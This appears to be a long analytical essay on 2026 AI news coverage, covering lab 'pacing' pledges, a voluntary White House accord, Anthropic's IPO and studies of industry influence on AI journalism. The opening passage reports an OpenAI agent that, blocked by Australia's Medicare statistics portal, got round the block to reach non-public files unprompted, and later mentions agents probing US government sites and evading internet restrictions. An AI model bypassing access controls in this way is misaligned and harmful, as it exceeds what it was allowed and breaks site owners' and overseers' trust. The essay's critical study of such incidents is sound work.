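The Australian case did the least damage of the three, but a government announced it. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when the Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent then chose to "scale the fence". It reached non-public files, but investigators had found no sign that it accessed anyone's personal details.

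TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by writing to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Albanese complained about the delay and the mailbox as much as about the hack. His government told the public 13 days after OpenAI notified the agency.

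His wording also cast the agent as the culprit. He said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", while OpenAI said its models had tried to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". SBS reported in its headline that the agent had hacked Medicare, although Marles said the Medicare system itself was untouched and the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) included a list of big Australian data breaches. The others had each exposed the records of hundreds of thousands or millions of people, and a reader could easily assume that this one had too.

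The case is worth taking more seriously than the damage suggests because nobody had told the agent to attack anything, whereas testers in the other two cases had told the models to break into something. Most of the early reports passed over this difference. The agent was doing the kind of research that office workers give to such agents every day.

### From "pause" to "pace"

During September, the main story changed from what the agents had done to how fast companies should build the next ones. Companies helped start this change, but employees had raised the question first, in a July letter. Early in September, Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X and called for a pause in development so that "superhuman" systems would not escape their makers' control.

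Chief executives responded within days. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed slower development in "nine startling hours". The headline is stronger than what they promised. According to the Indian news agency ANI, the firmest commitment of the day was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic made that commitment in the essay, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. It was worth having, because such evaluators could have told the public what happened at OpenAI in May and June, which METR could not, but it does not slow development.

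"Pace" is also milder than "pause". A company can pace itself while it continues to train and sell models, and nobody can easily tell when it has failed to do so. The open letter of March 2023 and Coxon had both asked for a pause. OpenAI had been writing about "pacing" since August, and Amodei now built a programme around the word. He later wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable".

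OpenAI did stop some work, each time in response to trouble. In August it held back its largest planned training runs after the Hugging Face attack and because of what Astra could do. Late in September it paused training of its most capable models again, and news agencies gave different reasons. The Associated Press linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, attributed it to an agent getting round internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press's explanation makes the pause look like a response to public embarrassment, while the Press Trust of India's makes it look like a safety system working as intended.

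On 23 September, Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Amodei spoke to the United Nations Security Council about the dangers of AI. The same day, Albanese, who was in New York for the General Assembly, told reporters about the Medicare breach. His government was complaining about OpenAI at the time.

*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, examined what the companies had to gain from their warnings. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said people were again discussing existential risk at the expense of dangers that already exist, such as AI in warfare. She thought the companies were more comfortable talking about existential risk than about those existing dangers. The reporter also included uncontrolled hacking incidents among the neglected subjects.

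Changing the subject from break-ins to the pace of AI development shifts blame from one company to a race that everyone is in. But the two subjects are connected, because the break-ins were the best available evidence that safeguards were falling behind. They also gave executives who had competed for years something to agree on.

### The White House replies

ABC News reported that President Donald Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Both used the version of the race frame in which the remedy is to build faster.

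On 29 September Trump signed an agreement with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press used Trump's own description, "self-police", in its headline.

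The accord set no limit on how fast companies could develop AI. It let Trump say he had dealt with the matter without regulating anyone, and it let the companies point to outside auditing, which OpenAI had already been telling reporters it would need if the government did not regulate.

### November and December

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He also proposed a federal law. It would require risk assessments, testing and resident evaluators, and would block models that became more capable without becoming safer, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, another Associated Press report.

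Amodei said that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. After the summer's news, many people would misread "over safety concerns" to mean that something had gone wrong. The word "paused" in that title is also a little strong. UA.News explained in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) that smaller research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

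The delay wasn't new either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, pointed out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) treated the delay as a revelation when the chief executive included it in an essay about safety.

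The blogger's main complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic could check the pause, because they had not seen the original date and would not see training begin. He accepted that some delay had happened, since a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. He also noticed that the law Amodei wanted would make laboratories wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, while Anthropic had set itself 14. These positions are less inconsistent than they sound, because a company that waits alone loses ground to rivals, whereas a law would make them all wait. But the longer wait depends on Congress.

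Other critics thought the plan was too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objected that Amodei asserted without argument that careful management could make the risks very small. He considered even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and doubted that they justified its part in the race. METR's November report on Anthropic had also contained no sign that the company was slowing down.

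OpenAI responded a few hours after Amodei's essay, as it had in September. Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far an AI system should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. By 2 December, leaders at Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also called for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios report.

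Sacks replied that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up protecting the companies they are supposed to restrain. In September, he and Trump had argued that the danger was a hoax. The new argument was different because a plan can be regulatory capture even if the danger is real.

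## How much of the coverage comes from the laboratories?

Companies prompt much of the news about AI, and many of the people quoted in it work for them. It is much less clear that the laboratories also decide how the news frames AI. In September 2026 the word "pace" spread from OpenAI's posts and Dario Amodei's essay to headlines within days, but anyone who looks for such cases will find some. To measure how much of the coverage comes from the laboratories, researchers have to count such cases across many articles and rule out other causes, such as the usual negativity of news.

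### Who gets quoted

The usual baseline is a British study from 2018, Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, which examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. People from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, made up 33% of the sources, nearly twice the share from universities and about six times the share from government. (The Reuters Institute's summary page, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, gives the 33% as a share of articles, but the researchers later described it as a share of sources.) Elon Musk was mentioned in 12% of articles.

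"Industry" here includes far more than the laboratories. The products in the news ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots, and most of their makers had no reason to issue warnings. The researchers complained that journalists repeated companies' claims about what AI could do for cancer or coffee delivery and rarely asked whether AI was the best solution.

A year later, the same institute studied which AI academics appeared in the news. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) listed the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, then searched 114 major news outlets for their names. The academics who also had ties to a company, about 16% of the total, received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the 300 had no mentions.

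Professors who appeared in the news as independent voices quite often also worked in the industry. But this result depends on very few people. Twelve academics accounted for 64.1% of all mentions, and nine of them had strong industry ties. Brennen and colleagues point out that prominence could also have led to the industry ties, because technology companies were hiring prominent researchers at the time. A journalist they interviewed complained that every academic in the field ended up at DeepMind. If Google hired a professor because she was already famous, her mentions would still count towards industry's share.

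*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) covers *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked for commercial technology companies. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations.

These numbers measure different things, so they do not show that industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024.

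| Study | Coverage | What the researchers counted | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | Five American newspapers, 2009–2018 | Articles with at least one source from a company | 64.7% |
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets, eight months | All sources | 33% |
| Brennen and colleagues | 114 British and American outlets, 1980–2019 | Mentions of highly cited AI academics | 64.8% |
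| Barakat | *New York Times*, January–March 2024 | People quoted | 67% |

An article that quotes one executive and three professors counts fully towards the first figure, but adds only one industry source out of four to a count like the second. Barakat also doesn't say how many articles she read, and she works for a public interest firm that studies the politics of technology. Her figure suggests that company people still dominated the quotations in one important newspaper.

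A newspaper can quote an industry often without believing it. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright a few days before Barakat's sample begins, yet its AI coverage still quoted people from their industry heavily. Framing is clearer in her close reading of the articles than in the percentages. Some articles referred to people from technology companies simply as "AI experts", while another called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". A story about competition with China mentioned unnamed "civil society groups and academics" only for their warning that debates about the race could hold back regulation of AI's harms, and did not report what they proposed.

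### Avoided controversy in Canada

Governments promote AI too, and in Canada their influence is hard to separate from the companies'. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge note in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (2023) that the federal government has committed more than a billion dollars to AI, which it has promoted through a national strategy since 2017. Canadian newspapers covered AI largely as business news, with few critical voices. In *Freezing out*, also published in 2023, the three researchers ask why debates about AI among scholars and policymakers so seldom reached the mainstream press. They call the process "freezing out" because it leaves a controversy cold.

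The Swedish study *Setting the AI Agenda* reports that the researchers link this to a shared aim of promoting Canadian AI as a national project, and to the weak position of journalists who have to rely on technical experts. It did not require any single laboratory to act. A business reporter might well cover a new research institute as an investment, and the people available to explain it would be those who had received the money. The researchers' recommendations to newsrooms, published by The Conversation, include following that money.

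Felix Simon, a researcher who studies AI and journalism, has made a similar complaint about more recent coverage. Straight Arrow News paraphrased him as saying that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny and focus on big releases, while underestimating the effects the technology already has. This is an informed impression, not a count, and there are plenty of exceptions, such as the writers who reported both of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores on launch day. In the same Straight Arrow News article, Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* defended some of the attention. He argued that when prominent people in AI say their product will put most people out of work, asking them about it is part of a reporter's job.

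Most of this research explains how companies make coverage more favourable, not more alarming. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 published studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and economic in focus. If industry sources made coverage positive before 2022, the same studies are not enough to show that they made it alarming afterwards.

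### Which frames came in press releases?

CSET's collection of American articles from 2012 to 2020 provides a rough check on which frames companies spread themselves. The think tank searched it for four frames: "AI Competition", "Economic Gold Rush", "World Without Work" and "Killer Robots". PR Newswire, which distributes press releases for a fee, was the largest single source of text that used them. Two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, were also among the top ten. CSET lists the counts for each source, so readers can calculate how much of each frame came from these three services.

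| Frame | Times found | From the three press-release services | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Competition | 1,702 | 509 | 30% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 78 | 11% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 301 | 45% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 36 | 8% |

About a quarter of the framed text in this news collection came from press releases. The true share may be higher, because some of the financial sites on the list probably republish press releases too. Press releases supplied nearly half of the uses of the "Economic Gold Rush" frame but very few of the uses of "Killer Robots". By contrast, the *New York Times* used "Killer Robots" 121 times and "Economic Gold Rush" 7 times. CSET notes that "Killer Robots" peaked in 2015, during a burst of activity by a campaign against autonomous weapons.

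Up to 2020, press releases mostly emphasized hope and rivalry, while fear came from newspapers and campaigners. The laboratories' later warnings look like a departure. But the earlier press releases came from all sorts of businesses, and a laboratory with a frightening result today is more likely to publish it on its own website than to pay PR Newswire to distribute it.

CSET's best-known result is that over 95% of articles about AI used none of the four frames. Only 3,207 of 125,567 did, or 2.6%. The researchers take this to mean that most coverage has no identifiable frame and may avoid political commentary altogether, as in plain financial reporting. That conclusion is too strong. They found the frames with keywords, and for "AI Competition" a phrase such as "arms race" had to appear within 20 characters of a mention of AI. The search could easily miss a story about two competing countries,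 so 2.6% is a minimum for the four frames. They also did not search for other frames, such as treating a laboratory's warning as publicity. Even a report on an AI company's quarterly profits has a frame by Entman's definition, because it selects what matters about AI.

### "Safety", "risk" and "ethics"

If the laboratories shape coverage, their influence might show in its vocabulary. A laboratory that writes about "safety" and rarely about "ethics" suggests that AI is a technical problem for engineers rather than one of fairness or power.

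*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 (3.8%) contained any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber had included the word.

| Term on OpenAI's website | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
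|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety, safely | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |

These are raw counts, not adjusted for how much OpenAI published each year. The company probably had far more to announce in 2024 than in 2022, so some of the growth in "safe" and "risk" may reflect more text. The count for "policy" peaks in 2017, when OpenAI did a lot of research on reinforcement learning, the training of programs by trial and reward. In that field a "policy" is the rule a program uses to choose its next action, so the peak probably has little to do with government.

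The row for "ethics" is also odd. Its yearly counts add up to 16, the number of articles that contain the word, even though five of those articles used it two or three times. The researchers may have counted articles for this term and individual uses for the others. If so, the word was used at most 26 times in ten years, still a tiny number.

OpenAI's own labels make the contrast plainer. Of the 52 research articles it had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven used the word "ethics" in the text. A larger share of papers for specialists used it (31 of 180), but reporters on a deadline are more likely to read the company's website.

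It is less clear what the contrast means. Wilfley and colleagues see a narrowing of the debate and connect it with "ethics-washing", in which a company uses ethics to protect its reputation without letting it limit what the company does. That description doesn't quite fit OpenAI, which hardly used the word "ethics". OpenAI could also discuss ethical problems without using the word. Its GPT-2 announcement warned about impersonation, abuse and fake news, which a search for "ethics" could miss.

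A close reading of what companies do write supports part of the criticism. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 safety documents from three companies that make chatbots. In these documents, they argue, risk is wide and urgent, and the answer is constant monitoring, testing and gradual release, which are largely in the companies' own hands. The companies share out responsibility among themselves, users and governments, so it is hard to tell who would answer for a failure. In Entman's terms the documents have a clear problem and remedy but nobody in particular to blame, much like the 2023 statement on extinction. (The three researchers start from the view that safety is a matter of power and inclusion, so they were likely to find documents about monitoring wanting.)

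None of this shows that journalists copied the laboratories' words. The rise in vague talk of "AI risks" that Ryazanov and colleagues measured in the press came at about the same time as the rise on OpenAI's website, but ChatGPT's success could have caused both. Governments were using the vocabulary too, so a reporter who wrote about "AI safety" in November 2023 could have taken the phrase from Britain's new AI Safety Institute.

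A better test would track how often the news used the words "ethics" and "safety" over the whole period. Ethics was gaining ground in American newspapers in 2018, so if reporters later took their vocabulary from the laboratories, it should have lost ground to safety. The Swedish researchers offer a small piece of evidence against this. They labelled each of 74 opinion articles about AI in Swedish newspapers by subject, and "ethics" was the most common label, given to 16 articles. But the researchers chose the label, and the articles themselves may not have used the word.

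### Is it AI, or is it just the news?

Reporters write cautionary stories about wars, banks and hospitals without prompting from AI laboratories. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) tried to find out how much of the caution in AI coverage is specific to AI. They gathered 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024, from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They also collected 4,000 articles that their search for AI had returned but that were mainly about other subjects.

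They then asked two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each story in a sentence, reduce it to two or three keywords and judge the story's tone. Words such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed" were typical of the morals of North American stories, while "prosperity" and "cooperation" were typical of those from elsewhere. An AI article counted as cautionary if any of its keywords belonged to a group about themes such as risk, regulation and harm.

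North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to be cautionary than the others. Once the researchers allowed for each article's tone, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points whichever newspaper they left out.

The adjustment can't quite show that two-thirds of North America's extra caution is just its usual negativity, because it uses the tone of the AI articles themselves. An article that warns about AI will often be negative because of the warning, so adjusting for tone removes some of the caution the researchers wanted to explain. Suppose a laboratory's announcement caused a hundred alarming stories in American newspapers and none in Indian ones. Those stories would be cautionary and negative, and the adjustment would attribute much of the difference between the countries to tone.

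The articles about other subjects provide a better comparison.

| Estimated share of negative articles | North America | Other regions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| About AI | 33.1% | 12.8–14.7% | 18–20 points |
| About something else | 40.8% | 14.9–24.5% | 16–26 points |

North American articles are more often negative than those from other regions, but the gap is about the same for AI articles as for all others. If North American journalists were especially alarmed by AI, the gap should be clearly larger for AI articles. In all four regions, AI articles were also less often negative than the rest. Both results fit with a North American press that is more negative in general and slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects.

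This comparison also has weaknesses. The comparison articles are not a random sample of news, because each had to match a search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", even if only by mistake, as with "Air India". The two models agreed only moderately on the most common keywords. The choice of regions also matters a good deal. The Chinese government controls most of the country's press, so a low share of negative stories there is hardly a neutral standard. *Setting the AI Agenda* summarises the work of another team, which compared American articles on generative AI with those from other English-language outlets and found the American ones more positive, mainly in local and specialist publications.

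Given this result, the gloomy tone of American AI coverage doesn't seem to need a special explanation, such as the influence of the laboratories. The laboratories could still have affected which dangers the negative stories were about.

### Different countries, different parties

The laboratories publish the same posts for everyone. If those posts largely determined what the press wrote about AI's dangers, outlets in different countries and with different politics should cover much the same dangers.

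Allaham and colleagues sorted the harms reported in English-language news from six countries into seven categories. Social, economic and environmental harms, such as inequality, appeared in 44.6% of South African articles and 25.1% of Israeli ones. Discrimination and toxic content were most prominent in Israel and South Africa, which the researchers tentatively connect with conflict in the Middle East and the legacy of apartheid. Nielsen describes a similar pattern in a comparison of Britain, China and India, where each country projected its own hopes and fears onto AI.

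Other differences between countries were small. The share of articles that mentioned deliberate misuse of AI, a regular subject of laboratory announcements since GPT-2, ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. Coverage of privacy and security did not differ reliably between countries. A common source could explain this similarity, but so could the fact that fraud and hacking are much the same everywhere.

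Political differences within the United States are harder to trace to the laboratories. In the American sample, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones, whereas the 2018 British study found that left-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination and bias. Some right-leaning outlets complained about Google's Gemini, which had portrayed the American founding fathers as people of colour, and about chatbots they considered biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested because of face recognition.

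No laboratory would have chosen either set of stories. The outlets' own politics decided who the victim was, and in the Gemini case the company was the villain. (The right-leaning group is small, at roughly 460 articles out of 7,893, so its percentages are less certain than the others.)

The bylines on Swedish opinion articles help check whether talk of extinction comes from industry. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. Only eleven articles were mainly about long-term or hypothetical dangers. Academics wrote eight of those, including four by a single mathematician, and people with company jobs wrote or co-wrote the other three. This does not look much like an industry campaign, but outsiders use opinion pages to be heard, while a company with a new model can get into the news pages without having to argue for anything.

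### What would show influence directly?

All of this evidence compares totals. To show that a laboratory influenced the press, a researcher would have to connect particular posts with particular articles.

Measuring how much of the coverage comes from the laboratories would be tedious but not difficult. Researchers would collect a laboratory's posts and their publication times, then gather every article on the same subject from the days before and after. Software can find word sequences shared by a post and an article, and can separate marked quotations from sentences that the reporter presents as their own. Two texts about the same model will share some phrases by chance, so the articles published before the post would show how much overlap to expect. Coders would also record the problem, cause, judgement and remedy in each text, without knowing which post belonged with which article.

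Shared mistakes can help show which articles drew on a laboratory's announcement, just as historians use shared copying errors to work out which manuscripts descend from which. Dates alone are less useful, because reporters under embargo publish at the same minute as the laboratory, and a laboratory can pick up its language from the press. Two useful examples are the "thousands of requests per second" in Anthropic's espionage report and the 2% rate of made-up answers in OpenAI's launch post for Astra, both of which the companies soon changed. Any article that contains one of these figures almost certainly took it from the company, directly or through another outlet.

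Reporters who copy a laboratory's number don't necessarily copy its framing, though. The best material for studying framing is an event that two organisations described differently, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July 2026. A researcher could check whose description reporters used before and after OpenAI's post, and whether outlets that OpenAI had briefed used different words from those it hadn't.

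In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University compared 462 British university press releases about health research with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories. When a press release overstated cause and effect, 81% of the stories did so too, compared with 18% when it did not. The same comparison would be harder for AI, because laboratories often publish no separate scientific paper, and their post is both the research report and the publicity.

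None of the studies of AI news described above matches posts to articles in this way. Allaham and colleagues removed press-release sites, which was reasonable for their purpose but excluded the texts that such a study would compare.

The nearest thing to direct evidence is what journalists told Brennen and colleagues in 2019. One British technology reporter estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some journalists strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did it regularly. A tabloid reporter described rewriting other people's articles as "bridging the line with stealing". Several journalists at tabloids and online outlets had to meet traffic targets, which pushed them towards subjects that had drawn readers before. So copying does happen, and many outlets can run a quotation that only one reporter obtained. The interviews don't show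 how often this happens, or whether it happens more with warnings than with product launches.

Even a good study that matches articles to laboratories' posts would miss how laboratories influence coverage by not publishing. OpenAI published nothing until August about the warning signs its staff had seen in May 2026, so there were no articles to match in June and July.

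## Are the laboratories' warnings a sales pitch?

People who call the laboratories' warnings a sales pitch may mean that a warning advertises a product's power, that it helps large companies get the rules they want, or that the people giving it don't believe it. Critics often switch between these claims within a paragraph, although evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. For example, a chief executive can make money by warning about his product and still be afraid of it.

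### Danger as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology's power. He was mainly complaining about other critics. Someone who warns that Facebook can control people's minds, for example, is repeating what the company would like advertisers to believe. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's remarks about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering to investors. Vice admitted in its introduction to *cyber big tech wants you to think ai will kill us all*, on which Vinsel was a guest, that the site's own journalists were often fond of criti-hype.

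Some people now use the word for something companies do themselves. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, uses it to mean exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. This is a more serious accusation than Vinsel's, which was only that critics were gullible. Jones calls the threat "very real", but complains that journalists repeat round numbers, such as a 10% chance of extinction, and seldom ask for evidence. Clea Bourne, who studies promotional culture at Goldsmiths, University of London, also treats doomsday hype as part of how the industry promotes AI.

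*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the clearest case that the warnings help to sell AI. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that AI companies need enormous investment, which makes sense only if their technology turns out to be extraordinarily powerful. Warning that it could end humanity makes it sound that powerful, and customers may conclude that it can certainly handle simple tasks such as answering emails. Serazio says the warnings have this effect whether or not anyone intends it, and he accepts that the risks may be real.

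Parmy Olson offered a psychological explanation in a Bloomberg column, which The Straits Times ran as *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. Studies since the 1940s have found that admitting the weaknesses in an argument can make it more persuasive, especially to a sceptical audience. It isn't obvious that this applies when a company warns that its product might kill its customers.

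Serazio's own research suggests that the companies don't think fear sells chatbots. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. But commercials are aimed at consumers, and investors might respond better to danger because they are betting on what the technology will become.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 offers a way to check this. In a letter to prospective shareholders, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". That is close to Serazio's argument that danger is a sign of power.

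The rest of the prospectus fits his argument less well. Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, about twice the share in the prospectus of SpaceX, which also develops AI. The risks included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But companies have a legal reason to list every risk, since investors can sue over hidden dangers. After a close reading of the filing, the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was playing the danger down and trying to sound like a normal company. He fears extinction himself, so he may have wanted stronger language than most readers would. Still, if danger attracted investors, Anthropic had little reason to understate it in the document it used to sell them shares.

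Danger can also put investors off. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), said that misbehaving models gave small investors reason to doubt whether the company could keep growing. WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The warnings didn't frighten investors away, but they may not have attracted them either, since the $16.3 billion Anthropic had taken in during the first half of the year was reason enough to buy.

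### Rules that favour large companies

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear that AI could cause human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. If governments responded to that fear by requiring licences, small developers would struggle to get them.

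The argument depends on fixed costs. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion article, explains that a large company can easily pay for an audit and a start-up can't. If an audit cost $10 million, that would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue for half a year, but it could be everything a small company has.

This objection applies to some rules more than others. A law that covered only the most capable models would exempt most start-ups. Townhall names Meta, with its open models, as the competitor most at risk, but also reports that Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so it could afford any audit. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would hurt open models far more, because nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. Trump's adviser David Sacks worries instead about businesses that adapt small models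 for their own use, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios report. These businesses would have to pay for compliance only if the law defined the models it covers broadly enough to include theirs.

The Associated Press examined who would do the auditing in its September 2026 analysis, which also appeared as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government agency that tests AI models. He said the companies were not asking for more oversight from that agency. They were promising to set their own terms for audits and to choose the evaluators. Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, added that there are no universal standards for such tests, so a company that chooses its evaluator also has some choice over what counts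 as passing. (Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluation group that would probably get more work if testing became compulsory.)

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, described how Anthropic and OpenAI could gain an advantage over smaller rivals without a law. If the two look like the safest companies, investors and suppliers of computing power may prefer them. He called this "creating a wall or a moat" and expected the companies to make a lot of money from it.

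When the Associated Press asked both companies for a response, neither denied that it might benefit. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years, which is relevant to whether it invented its concern for the listing. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most capable models, which bears on whether OpenAI has given anything up. She said the public wanted to be sure that AI development was safe, and that this "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

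OpenAI had been frank about its political aims earlier that month. On 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, OpenAI published an essay by its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (Malone, 2026), a hostile blog post, quotes its conclusion: "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it". OpenAI evidently saw the public's alarm as an opportunity, as did campaigners who want stricter rules. People who want a law generally try to pass it while the public is worried.

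### Do the speakers believe it?

In September, Sacks gave CBS News an argument for thinking the warnings are insincere, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. He said it made no sense for Dario Amodei to run a company like Anthropic if he thought its technology would end humanity. Anthropic usually answers that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have careful developers among the leaders.

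That answer is convenient for Anthropic, but the company may still believe it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) wrote that after years of judging corporate claims, he thought Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator who fears AI. Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff were worried, but called its mission hypocritical because the company's work on AI made it acceptable for anyone to build it.

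People at the companies seem to be worried in private too, which suggests that the warnings are not an act. In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote in an email to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He had concluded that almost certainly no one could, and he suggested starting a project of their own. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. More recently, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

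The fear is also older than the laboratories' products. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control eventually, and the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Today's companies are therefore unlikely to have invented the idea to sell chatbots, though they could still have started using it for that purpose later.

Many of the people who warn about AI have no product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng in 2023 that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the theory of a plot by large companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. He still fears that AI could kill everyone, yet he told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's desire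 for action. Critics who treat the warnings as a single campaign tend to overlook people like him, who believe in the danger but distrust what the companies say about it.

Campaigners aren't completely separate from the companies, however. Townhall points out that Jaan Tallinn, who has invested in Anthropic, also helps to fund groups that warn about AI. This is a conflict of interest and worth disclosing. But Tallinn was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so the conflict doesn't show that his investment led to his concern.

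The companies' defenders also point to sacrifices made for caution, such as pausing training and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. El Balad's *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that both companies described their voluntary steps as costly. Sacks had already given a good reply to this in a September post, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that a company whose product causes a serious cyberattack could face huge claims for damages, and that customers dislike unpredictable models, so slowing down was simply good business. If he is right, a pause still shows that a company believes its model could cause expensive trouble, which is evidence against the idea that it made the danger up.

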